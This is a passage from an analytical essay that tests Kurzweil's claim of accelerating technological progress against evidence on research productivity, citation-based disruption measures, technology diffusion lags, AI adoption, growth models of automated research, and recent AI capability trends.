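All these cases share the weakness of following existing fields. Research on vacuum tubes would have shown steeply falling returns by 1960, just as transistors were taking over. Returns may fall in every field while new fields keep the overall return constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this possibility by dividing the growth of American total factor productivity (TFP) by the country's total research effort. The result fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Slower TFP growth accounts for less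 than a factor of two of the 41-fold fall, and rising research effort accounts for the rest. On these figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant.

### Have economists miscounted the researchers?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how a few assumptions could reverse the result for chips. They start with the narrower, eightfold rise in effort. If half of that research went into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is fourfold. If the best engineers also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher had a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. And if older and more bureaucratic companies made it twice as hard to put an idea into production, ideas for better chips have become twice as easy to find.

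Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant, and offer the exercise only to show how uncertain the figure is. The first two steps correct the measure of effort, but the last two only explain why researchers achieved less. If chip companies lost their best people and became slower, a dollar of research still produced less progress. So even under Guzey and colleagues' assumptions, research productivity fell at least fourfold.

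Bloom and colleagues say their method already allows for falling talent, because weaker researchers earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows talent so closely. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If doubling their number yields only 1.7 times as many ideas, the 18-fold rise in effort is equivalent to about a ninefold one, which would halve the measured fall.

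### What counts as one idea?

The definition of an idea affects the result far more than the number of researchers does. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves a technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues point out that an idea might instead add a fixed number of transistors. Yearly additions of transistors were about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971, and 18 times as many researchers produced them. Under the second definition, research productivity would have risen 64,000-fold.

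The last column below shows the same check for the other cases. It is based on the official TFP gains for the 1960s and 2000s and on the assumption, which is roughly true, that corn yields rose by the same amount every year.

| Case | If each idea adds a fixed percentage | If each idea adds a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | Fell 18-fold | Rose 64,000-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | Fell 12-fold | Fell about fivefold |
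| US economy, 1960s–2000s | Fell eightfold | Fell about sixfold |

The choice of definition affects whether research productivity rose or fell only for chips, because only chips improved exponentially. Corn yields and TFP gained about as much each year at the end of the period as at the beginning, but with several times the research effort, so research productivity fell on either definition.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition varies, since Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life and everything else in percentages. In a reply that the critics published with their essay in 2021, Bloom and colleagues said that ideas have no natural unit and that they chose percentages because exponential growth raises living standards. They added that if exponentially growing research yields only linear progress, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

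The critics are right that the title claims more than the method can show, since the method measures how hard it is to sustain a growth rate. But percentages are the right choice for testing Kurzweil's law, because his equations link the percentage growth rate to spending.

Guzey and colleagues also question TFP as a measure of technological progress, since it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982 while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. Recessions do distort TFP over periods that short. But for research productivity to have stayed constant over the four decades since the 1960s, true TFP growth in the 2000s would have to have been nearly 9% a year, instead of the measured rate of about 1%.

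### Ideas or growth?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. It links patents to confidential census records covering all American companies with employees. Research spending tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same pattern Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017.

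Fort and colleagues also found that when a company's research spending rose by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and 4.8% by the mid-2010s. The link between a company's patents and its later growth did not weaken. The growth that patents don't predict declined, especially after 2002. They suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas.

Earlier studies found that patents per research dollar were falling, partly because they used data on listed companies or manufacturers. Fort and colleagues find the same fall among listed companies, but not when they weight patents by citations or count only breakthroughs. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), who studied the productivity slowdown in American manufacturing, also conclude that a lack of innovation effort didn't cause it.

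This is the best evidence against the view that ideas are getting harder to find, although many ideas never become patents, and the typical patent may cover less than it used to. But it gives Kurzweil's law little support. US residents received fewer than four times as many patents in 2017 as in 1977, while doubling every ten years would have meant 16 times as many.

### The burden of knowledge

If ideas do get harder to find, one reason may be that researchers have more to learn first. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones starts from the fact that knowledge accumulates but nobody is born with any of it. Each generation can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialise more narrowly, which makes people depend on teams.

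The microprocessor is his example of the second response. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture at Intel but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin built the chip, and he may have been the only person in the world able to do it.

Jones tested the idea on American patents, after finding the ages of 55,000 inventors. He found three trends:

| Measure | Change per decade |
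|---|---|
| Age at first patent | 0.6 years older |
| Inventors per patent | 17% more |
| Specialisation | 6% more |

The average age at which Nobel laureates and other great inventors made their main discovery similarly rose, by six years over the 20th century.

Jones's model also makes a less obvious prediction, which the data confirm. Inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more and work in larger teams, but they don't study for longer than other inventors. If longer training were simply a fashion, there would be no reason to expect this.

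These trends are too small to explain the whole fall in research productivity. Starting 0.6 years later shortens a forty-year career by about 1.5%. Team size grew by 17% a decade, or 1.6% a year. Even if larger teams produced no more than smaller ones, this would explain only about a third of the 5% yearly fall that Bloom and colleagues find for the economy. The amount researchers must learn also doesn't have to keep growing, because, as Jones notes, a new theory can replace or simplify older ones.

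### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Another way to judge research is to ask whether it replaces earlier work or adds to it. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk asked this of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents.

Their index depends on what later authors cite. Suppose paper F cites two older papers, A and B, and ten papers cite at least one of the three over the next five years. A later paper that cites F alone suggests that F made the older work unnecessary. One that cites F together with A or B suggests that F built on it. The index is

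(citing F alone − citing F with A or B) / (citing any of the three)

It runs from −1, for work that only consolidates, to 1, for work that fully displaces its predecessors.

| Version of the example | Cite F alone | Cite F with A or B | Cite only A or B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F mostly replaces older work | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| F mostly builds on older work | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| First row again, but the database lacks F's references | 8 | 0 | – | 1 |

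Park and colleagues found that the average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. The average for patents fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

The last row of the table shows the main problem. If a database has no record of what F cited, every later paper that cites F seems to cite it alone, and F gets the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that most papers and patents with that score had no recorded references. Such records became rarer as databases improved, which pulled the average down, and Holst and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the decline to this.

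Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline in disruptiveness remains statistically significant after they exclude works without recorded references. Both sides can be right, because a smaller decline can still be significant in a sample of millions.

However, a few bad records can greatly affect the results. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined an earlier finding that review articles, which summarise a field, are less disruptive than the papers they review. Excluding works with no references, which made up under 3% of the papers, reversed the finding, so that reviews scored as more disruptive than the original research. This suggests that the index is probably measuring something other than disruption.

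Longer reference lists cause a separate bias. The more papers authors cite, the more likely they are to cite F's predecessors along with F, even if F is no less original. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) finds the evidence for this bias convincing but warns that correcting for it may hide a real effect, because original papers may have less to cite. For example, the physicist Jorge Hirsch cited only six works in his 2005 paper proposing the h-index, now a common measure of a scientist's output.

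*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many studies that also found a decline. In one, the average disruption score of 50.9 million papers dropped from 0.134 to 0.001 between 1945 and 2016. Most of these studies use similar citation data and so share the same biases. The exceptions are more informative. Economics papers that use machine learning are more disruptive than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010. Longer reference lists alone wouldn't produce that difference, so the index seems to reflect some real changes. Other researchers reject the index completely, as the title of *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) shows.

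Even at face value, the finding doesn't mean that science has slowed, because Park and colleagues report that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same while the total grew many times over. Major advances came at a constant rate but took more and more effort, which is similar to what Bloom and colleagues find for chips.

### Breakthroughs measured from text

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy avoided citations by comparing the wording of US patents from 1840 onwards. In their 2021 paper *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, a patent is important if it resembles later patents much more than earlier ones:

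importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

The highest-scoring patents, called breakthroughs, came in three waves. Electricity and transport led the first in the late 19th century, chemicals and electricity the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications the third, from the mid-1980s. The digital wave is the only peak since 1950, and the 1950s and 1960s, when TFP grew fastest, were a low period for breakthroughs.

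The two records could be consistent if breakthroughs take a few decades to affect the economy. Breakthroughs from the 1920s and 1930s would then have contributed to growth in the 1950s and 1960s. But the digital wave is now about forty years old, and TFP growth matched its earlier pace only from 1996 to 2004.

The method has its own bias towards computing. A patent scores well if many later patents use similar words, and companies filed huge numbers of software patents from the 1990s. Fort and colleagues use the same measure and find that manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s, when companies in information, management and professional services accounted for 66%. The shift could have occurred because invention moved into computing, or because computing companies became more inclined to patent their inventions.

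### When the counts inflate

A raw count of papers or patents is even less reliable, because it can rise when papers become easier to write or patents easier to obtain, without any increase in discoveries.

Extrapolating a patent count can go badly wrong. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2027 to the running total of US patents since 1980. On that curve, yearly patents should have risen about fivefold between 2010 and 2020, but they rose by roughly 60%.

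Their theory is more useful than the fit. If inventors make new inventions by combining any two old ones, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the total, which produces hyperbolic growth. But if inventions become obsolete quickly enough, the stock of useful ones stays limited and growth eventually becomes linear, although it still looks hyperbolic early on. The growing stock of inventions, which Kurzweil counts as an almost limitless resource, therefore produces acceleration only if inventors can keep using the old ones.

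### Does falling research productivity refute the law?

In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Southwood (2019) surveyed most of the measures then available. They found that progress per person had slowed on many of them, while totals were usually doing well. World output, for example, was still growing by 3% to 4% a year. How fast progress seems depends on which kind of measure gets more weight. Fort and colleagues' work on patents and the errors in the disruption index have since made the decline per researcher less certain, but later work hasn't shown that the total doubles every decade.

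Kurzweil argued that successful technologies attract more money, and the 18-fold rise in chip research is a good example. He never claimed that each researcher would keep producing as much progress, so falling research productivity doesn't refute his claim that information technologies improve exponentially.

It does refute his explanation for why their growth rate should rise. Bloom and colleagues summarise how fast improvement becomes harder with the equation

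growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

A is the level of technology, S the effective number of researchers and α a constant. The larger β is, the faster returns diminish. The equation has the same form as the general version of Kurzweil's, dW/dt = k · N · W^p, with p equal to 1 − β.

| | β | Strength of feedback, p |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's equations | 0 | 1 |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| US economy | 3.4 | −2.4 |

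Kurzweil was nearly right about chips. Better technology made further additions much easier, though slightly less than proportionally. That small difference turns a double exponential into an ordinary one. With p at 0.8 and research effort growing by 6.8% a year, the growth rate settles at 34% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. For the economy as a whole, p is negative, so each advance makes the next one harder.

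Growth of this kind lasts only while research effort keeps growing. If effort stopped rising, the equation implies that the growth rate for chips would halve in about 14 years, and TFP growth of 1.5% a year would halve in about 20. But American research effort can't keep doubling every 13 years for long. Research spending is now about 3.5% of national output, and if the workforce grows by 0.5% a year, sustaining that doubling would push the share to 100% in about 70 years, unless machines take over much of the research.

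## Timing how quickly inventions spread

People could experience faster change even if inventors kept working at the same pace, if each invention reached them sooner. As evidence that inventions are spreading faster, Kurzweil gives the number of years six technologies took to go from invention to use by a quarter of Americans: 35 for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the Web. He also derived his ten-year doubling from these figures. The Economist later charted them, and Pew Research Center discussed the chart when the Web turned 25.

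### When does the clock start?

Kurzweil starts timing different technologies at different stages. For radio he starts in 1897, when Guglielmo Marconi was sending Morse code, and for television in 1926, the year of the first public demonstration. For the mobile phone he starts in 1983, when the first handset went on sale, ten years after engineers had demonstrated it. His timings for the older technologies therefore include years of development that his timing for the mobile phone leaves out.

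The choice of start date can change these times considerably. Radio became available to the American public in 1920, according to McGraw-Hill Education's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013). Counting from that year cuts the time radio took to reach a quarter of Americans from 31 years to 8. Counting from the mobile phone's 1973 demonstration raises its time from 13 years to 23.

The table applies one rule at a time to all six technologies. The last column shows roughly how long each took to spread from a quarter of Americans to half, a measure that doesn't depend on the date of invention.

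| Technology | Reached a quarter in | Kurzweil's figure (years) | From first demonstration | From first sale or regular service | From a quarter to a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1911 | 35 | 35 | 33 | 35 |
| Radio | 1928 | 31 | 31 | 8 | 3 |
| Television | 1952 | 26 | 26 | 13 | 2 |
| Personal computer | 1991 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Mobile phone | 1996 | 13 | 23 | 13 | 5 |
| Web | 1998 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

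Measured from first sale, radio spread almost as fast in the 1920s as the Web did in the 1990s, and the personal computer took twice as long as radio. Television's 13 years include about four in which American factories made no sets because of the war. Television is the fastest of all in the last column. Adoption times fall, though not steadily, when measured from the first demonstration, so the trend comes mostly from a shorter wait between demonstration and sale.

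Writing for Your Life's *Technological acceleration* quotes another counterexample, from the writer Steven Johnson. High-definition television took about ten years to move from niche to mainstream use, as colour television had four decades earlier. Johnson proposed a "10/10 rule" for 20th-century broadcasting, under which each new system took a decade to build and another decade to find a mass audience.

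### Thresholds, countries and existing networks

The telephone's spread looks even slower if the threshold is half of American households, which it reached only in about 1946, partly because many families gave up their phones during the Depression. The timing also depends on whether one counts households or people. In 1911 the country had fewer than one telephone for every ten people, so Kurzweil's figure of a quarter must refer to households. Mobile phones are personal, and subscriptions did not reach a quarter of the population until 1998, two years later than his figure implies.

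Only the step from the mobile phone to the Web supports a ten-year doubling, and that result depends on the choice of country. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, observes that outside the United States mobile phones spread much more quickly than the Web because they were cheaper and easier to learn. Worldwide, mobile subscriptions passed one for every four people in 2004, and internet users passed a quarter of the population in 2009. Counting from Kurzweil's start dates, the mobile phone took 21 years and the Web took 18, so his method gives a halving time of 36 years instead of nine.

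The telephone spread slowly in large part because it needed its own network. World Economic Forum (2018) describes a "last-mile problem", in which connecting customers became harder and more expensive towards the edges of the network, and reports that landlines reached 80% of American households only in the 1960s. Tablet computers went from almost nothing to half of households in about five years, but their buyers already had electricity and usually an internet connection. GlobeChart's *Adoption Curves of Major Technologies* points out that the early internet ran over telephone and cable lines, so the Web's seven-year spread depended partly on wires that telephone companies had spent a century laying.

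### Arrival and depth of use

Kurzweil's six examples are all successful communications or computing products in one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much broader sample of 15 technologies, including ships, railways, electricity, steelmaking and MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries.

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from the shape of the growth in its use. Leaving out the adjustments for income, the curve is

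ln Y(t) = a + b · t + c · ln(t − τ − D)

Y is the amount of the technology in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the delay between invention and the technology's arrival in the country. Use grows steeply just after arrival and then more slowly, so a curve that is still steep implies a recent arrival. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of steam and motor ships to a patent of 1788, and estimate that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They discarded almost a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

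The average lag between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it was 47 years, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). The lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This supports Kurzweil's general claim, but the trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the digital era brought no extra acceleration.

Part of the trend may be an artefact of the data ending in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than 20 years, and its average leaves out countries it had not reached by 2003. Steam and motor ships, whose invention is dated to 1788, can show lags of more than two centuries.

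Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and added a second quantity, the depth of use after arrival. A longer delay moves a country's curve to the right, while shallower use moves it down. The two changed in opposite ways:

| | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Change in delay per year of invention date | −0.8% | −1.1% |
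| Change in depth of use, relative to the West | None, by definition | −0.5% |

New technologies reached poorer countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap in how much people used them widened. A country might get its first mobile phones soon after the United States and still have far fewer per person decades later. On average, countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western countries did.

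At those rates, the delay halves about every 90 years in Western countries and every 65 years elsewhere. In the West, inventions of the 2010s would arrive 1.6 times as fast as those of the 1950s, and elsewhere 1.9 times as fast. If the speed doubled every ten years, they would arrive 64 times as fast.

### Technologies that still spread slowly

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, updated this work with electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. These are their average delays for everything invented since 1950:

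| Technology | Invention date used | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 |
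| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Without the three energy technologies, the delay hardly changed for inventions from 1950 to 1973, then fell sharply. For inventions after 1990, Fink and colleagues estimate that it shrank by 5.7% a year, halving about every 12 years, which is close to Kurzweil's rate. But that estimate is based on three versions of one technology. The start dates are also inconsistent, because the delay is measured from a prototype for mobile phones but from the commercial launch for each network. Measured from their first sale in 1983, mobile phones had a delay of four years, shorter than 2G or 3G.

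The gap in depth of use between developing and advanced economies also seems to have reversed. Developing economies score 35% higher than advanced ones on 4G, after lagging behind on almost every older technology. However, the 4G figures include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

The start-date problem is worst for electric cars. Their 37-year delay is counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973 to 2010, the year the data begin. Counting from the first long-range model in 2008 would give a delay of two years, and counting from the electric cars that Americans drove in the 1890s would give more than a century.

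Electric cars have spread slowly, whichever starting date one chooses. In 2024, 16 years after that first long-range model, they made up around 2% of the cars on American roads. In Norway, which taxed petrol cars heavily and exempted electric ones, their share passed a quarter that year. Heat pumps, which warm a building by drawing heat from the air or ground outside, have been on sale to American households since the 1950s. About one in seven American homes used one as its main heating in 2020, compared with about 60% of buildings in Norway.

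New kinds of cars and boilers spread slowly partly because people replace their old ones only when they wear out. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road. Even if every new one were electric, electric vehicles would need more than four years to make up a quarter of the total. New kinds of phones can spread faster because a phone lasts only a few years, and people can start using a website without throwing anything away.

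### Where AI fits on the scale

AI chatbots have spread faster than anything on Kurzweil's list. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2024 about 23% of American adults had tried it, so it took about a year and a half to reach a quarter of them. Fink and colleagues report roughly 500 million monthly users worldwide by mid-2023.

ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. The new infrastructure it needs is in data centres rather than homes, and technology companies pay for it in advance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts the world's AI-related investment in 2026 at more than $1 trillion.

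The start date is again debatable. If Marconi's Morse transmitter counts as the invention of radio, then ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, could count as the invention of the chatbot, which would mean chatbots took 58 years to spread.

The measure of use matters even more:

| Measure | Latest figure | Years from ChatGPT's launch to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used ChatGPT | 34% (early 2025) | About 1.5 |
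| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Under 4 |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Under 4 |
| Businesses that use AI | 25% | About 4 |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Not reached after 4 |

The 53% and 16% are Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026, from Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. The weekly figure comes from a separate study involving Gallup, which Chalfant (2026) reported in October in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. Television and radio had no comparable gap because most families who bought a set used it every day.

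The business figure comes from a Census Bureau survey, which Lichtenberg reported in December. Part of its rise reflects a change in the survey question, which used to cover AI use in producing goods or services and since November 2025 has covered use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The figure also gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

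Economic effects are further behind. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, with no recent increase. This can exceed the Census Bureau's 25% because McKinsey's survey leans towards large companies, which are more likely to use AI. Workers are more positive. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports a Gallup poll in which 65% said AI had made them more productive. That is more than the share of employees who use AI at work, so the figure presumably covers only some employees.

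A widely used technology can still have a small effect on output. If 28% of employees use AI every week and it makes each of them 5% more productive, total output rises by 1.4%. Spread over four years, that adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary yearly swings. The effect could grow without any new users if people used AI for more of their work, or if firms reorganised around it, as factories eventually did with electric motors.

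### What faster adoption shows about invention

Shorter delays can make inventions arrive more often even if inventors never speed up. Suppose they produce one major invention every ten years from 1900, the first takes 50 years to reach the public, and the delay shrinks by 4.3 years per decade, as in Comin and Hobijn's data:

| Year of invention | Delay (years) | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 50.0 | 1950.0 |
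| 1910 | 45.7 | 1955.7 |
| 1920 | 41.4 | 1961.4 |
| 1930 | 37.1 | 1967.1 |

The public gets a new invention every 5.7 years, 75% more often than inventors produce one. That pace stays constant until the delay reaches zero, then falls back to one every ten years, the rate at which inventors produce them. If the delay shrinks by a constant percentage instead, the gap between the two rates narrows gradually. At the Western rate of 0.76% a year, inventions reach the public about 60% more often than inventors produce them when the delay is 50 years, but only 8% more often when it is 10.

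The speed of adoption is also a poor measure of an invention's importance. Threads, a social network much like Twitter, gained 100 million users in five days in July 2023 because its owner, Meta, let people join with their Instagram accounts. Heat pumps could replace most of the fuel people burn to warm their homes, but they have taken seventy years to reach one in seven American homes.

Faster adoption could indirectly speed up invention. Researchers would get better instruments and software sooner, and companies that sell a product sooner would have more money for research. Either effect should appear as more inventions or faster improvement, which adoption times don't measure.

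## Judging whether AI has restarted acceleration

Faster adoption doesn't show that invention is speeding up. AI could speed up invention by doing research, and a standard economic model of research gives the conditions needed for growth rates to rise.

### More people, more ideas

The model is Bloom and colleagues' equation, rewritten to show yearly additions to technology and with an extra exponent, λ, on the number of researchers:

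dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is again the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.4 times as many ideas. φ is the strength of feedback, called p in the general version of Kurzweil's equation.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). It rises when

λ · (growth rate of L) > (1 − φ) · g

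Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that φ is below 1 for both chips and the whole economy. If so, the growth rate can rise only while the number of researchers grows fast enough.

For most of history, better technology raised that number directly. Better farming fed more children, some of whom grew up to improve farming further. Population then grows faster than exponentially. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates:

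N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is world population and t is the year. The formula gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, 6.9 billion in 2000 and 27 billion in 2020. The actual figures were about 3 billion, 6.1 billion and 7.9 billion. The formula gives an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive.

The economist Michael Kremer tested the explanation in 1993, using population estimates going back a million years. If more people have more ideas, population growth should speed up as population rises, and he found that it roughly did until the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is suggestive,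 but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea in 2020 to the value of everything the world produces. His model includes random shocks, such as wars and plagues. When he fitted it to estimates of output since 10,000 BC, it gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He took this as a sign that the world economy can be unstable, not as a literal forecast. The early estimates are little more than educated guesses.

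The feedback broke around 1960, when better technology stopped producing more people. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because families had fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Governments and companies kept the number of researchers growing by hiring a larger share of the workforce, but with φ below 1, steady growth in their number eventually produces only steady growth in technology. The model therefore predicts acceleration until about 1960 and none afterward, which fits the productivity record much better than a ten-year doubling does.

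### When machines do the research

If machines can do research, the number of researchers can again rise with technology. Suppose L is proportional to A^η, so that a 1% improvement in technology brings η% more research labour. The growth rate then rises if

φ + λ · η > 1

The table shows one case on each side of this condition and one exactly on it. Technology initially grows by 10% a year, λ is 0.5 and η is 1.

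| | φ = 0.2 (sum 0.7) | φ = 0.5 (sum 1) | φ = 0.8 (sum 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after 10 years | 7.7% | 10% | 14% |
| Growth rate after 20 years | 6.3% | 10% | 25% |
| Growth rate after 30 years | 5.3% | 10% | 100% |
| Level of technology after 30 years | 8.5 times | 20 times | 2,200 times |

In the last column, technology becomes infinite after 33 years. With the same φ of 0.8 but a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate would instead fall to 6.3% after 30 years.

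The condition is much easier to meet in computing than in the whole economy. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that η must exceed 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy. This means that doubling chip technology would have to increase research effort by only 15%, while doubling total factor productivity would have to increase it about tenfold.

AI software may be the most favourable case. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so η equals 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

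Even then, capability need not become infinite in a finite time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this happens only if the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first AI system takes 12 months to design one twice as capable, and each later system takes half as long as the one before. Capability would then be infinite after 24 months. But if training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, capability ends up doubling every three months, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

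### Bottlenecks

Research also includes tasks that machines may not be able to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones first circulated in 2017, found that fully automating research could in principle produce infinite growth, but that an essential task that improves slowly can hold back everything else, however good machines become at the rest.

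The simplest version treats research as a series of tasks that all have to happen. If machines take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the work automated | Machines ten times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
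| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, so growth can stay modest through decades of partial automation. A long record of modest growth is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if those last tasks were automated.

### Have AI capabilities sped up?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. This table tracks the record score, using Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026. The final score comes from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data.

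| Record-holder | Released | Score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 27 |

When the index rises by a steady number of points per year, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures this length as the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model can complete about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, so its doubling time had fallen from about seven and a half months to three and a half. A steeper line on the index corresponds to this kind of rise in the growth rate, which Kurzweil predicted for information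 technology.

The increase in 2024 is well established. Epoch AI dates it to April, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

AI doing research can't have caused the change, which came at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help, as Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, points out. He suspects that laboratories were expanding expensive new training methods from a very low starting point, which they can do only once. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would already take up a sizeable part of computing budgets.

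The index shows no such slowdown yet. A straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024 would have reached about 167 in November 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly half a year ahead of trend. The 27 points a year in the last row is less reliable, because it covers only five months and each score is uncertain by about three points. Measuring from the December 2025 record instead gives 21 points a year, one and a half times the earlier trend. A second acceleration is likely, but a few more records at the old pace would erase most of the measured increase.

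Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on work its own staff do, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. An index can keep rising for some time before a model can take over a whole job.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

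Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

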